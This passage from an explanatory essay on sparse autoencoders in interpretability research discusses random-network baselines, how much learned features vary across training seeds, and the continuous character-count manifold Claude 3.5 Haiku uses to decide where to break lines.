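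Most replies to the paper accepted the result but disputed its importance. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter attributed part of the similarity to the scoring method and was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. Others pointed out that single-token latents inflate the average score because they are the easiest to describe. Earlier control experiments had also supported SAEs. Heap and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment in which description scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In another experiment, on chess games, SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained models than from random ones.

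Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score is evidence of learned features only if it exceeds the score for a random network, preferably after excluding latents that respond to a single token. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE recovered a network's true list of features, retraining it from different random weights should give the same list. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order. Because latents have no natural order, an algorithm matched them one-to-one across the two SAEs to maximize total similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity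 of at least 0.7 in both cases.

The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents in an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents, but only 30% in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. Many unshared latents still had clear descriptions. For example, one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases had a score of 0.865, but a similarity of only 0.10 to its partner in the second SAE. On average, though, shared latents had better descriptions.

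Some latents seem to recur reliably across SAEs, while others depend on the particular run. Two of Paulo and Belrose's results count against the simpler explanation that the true list of features is longer than the dictionary and each SAE finds a different random part of it. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. If each of the others had an independent 42% chance of containing a given latent, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would have no match. Larger dictionaries should also overlap more, because each would cover more of the list, but they overlapped less.

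SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable across runs than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents shared. Longer training also increased the overlap. TopK's instability is surprising because it found nearly all the features in artificial data where features were equally common, so two runs on those data would have agreed. Real activations must differ from those data in some important way. Their features may be correlated or unequally common, or there may be no fixed list of features to find.

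Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Two different divisions can both be accurate, as when one SAE has a single latent for L and another has two. But a claim that a network has a particular feature is stronger if the feature appears again when the SAE is trained with another seed.

### A variable that is never absent

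Some properties that a network represents aren't sparse. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens in the current line, compare the total with the line width, and check whether the next word fits.

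Every token has a position in its line, so this variable is always present. An L1 penalty applies to a latent on every token that activates it, which discourages using a single latent for such a variable. The researchers trained a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, with 10 million latents, and it represented position with ten of them instead of one. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters into the line and another from about 45 to 65, and at most positions two were active at once.

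The ten latents approximate a continuous curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variance between these averages. Within these six dimensions, the averages follow a twisting curve. Removing the six-dimensional part had a large effect only where the next token was a line break, and replacing it with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line. The researchers describe this part of the space as densely active, so the latents are sparse because they divide up the curve, not because the underlying variable is sparse.

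The curve also explains the comparison with the line width more simply. In a simplified version, a count of $i$ characters corresponds to the angle $i\theta$ on a circle, and a line width of $k$ to the angle $k\theta$. If an attention head rotates one of them by $\delta\theta$ before comparing them, the match is

$$\cos\big((k - i - \delta)\,\theta\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $\delta$ characters remain. One rotation works for every line width. A description in terms of latents would have to list which count latents go with which width latents. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that align the two curves in this way, each with a different offset, and call the longer list of interactions a "complexity tax".

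The latents were still essential to the discovery. The team first tried probes and interventions without them and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The latents showed which quantities to study, and similar latents appeared in dictionaries of different sizes. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. The geometric description took a lot of work, and it was feasible because the variable was a simple count.

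### From a sparse description to the network's computation

An SAE is trained only on activations, so its training can't distinguish directions that later layers use from directions that merely occur. Its success shows that the activations have an approximate sparse description, but not that the network computes with the parts of that description. The fully trained JumpReLU SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments left 15% of the variance unexplained, and Chanin and colleagues had to add the SAE's error back before their interventions to avoid changing the model's output.

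Interventions provide some of the missing evidence. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that responds to apostrophes, this mainly made "s" less likely as the next token, as expected from its description. But removing a latent means subtracting a vector, and the network responds to that vector the same way whichever dictionary it came from. The latent for "short" had a large effect because it contained the S direction, not because the word and its first letter are a single feature in the network. Likewise, an SAE with random directions can score around 0.6 on causal editing. A successful edit shows that a direction affects the output, but another dictionary could divide the same activations differently and allow equally good edits.

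Evidence about the computation itself has to include the weights that act on the activations. In the line-breaking study, the attention heads' weights line up the curves for character count and line width, and the offsets between the curves predict the number of remaining characters at which each head responds. Few SAE latents have been checked in a comparable way. Such checks are easier in weight-sparse models because each unit has few connections to follow.
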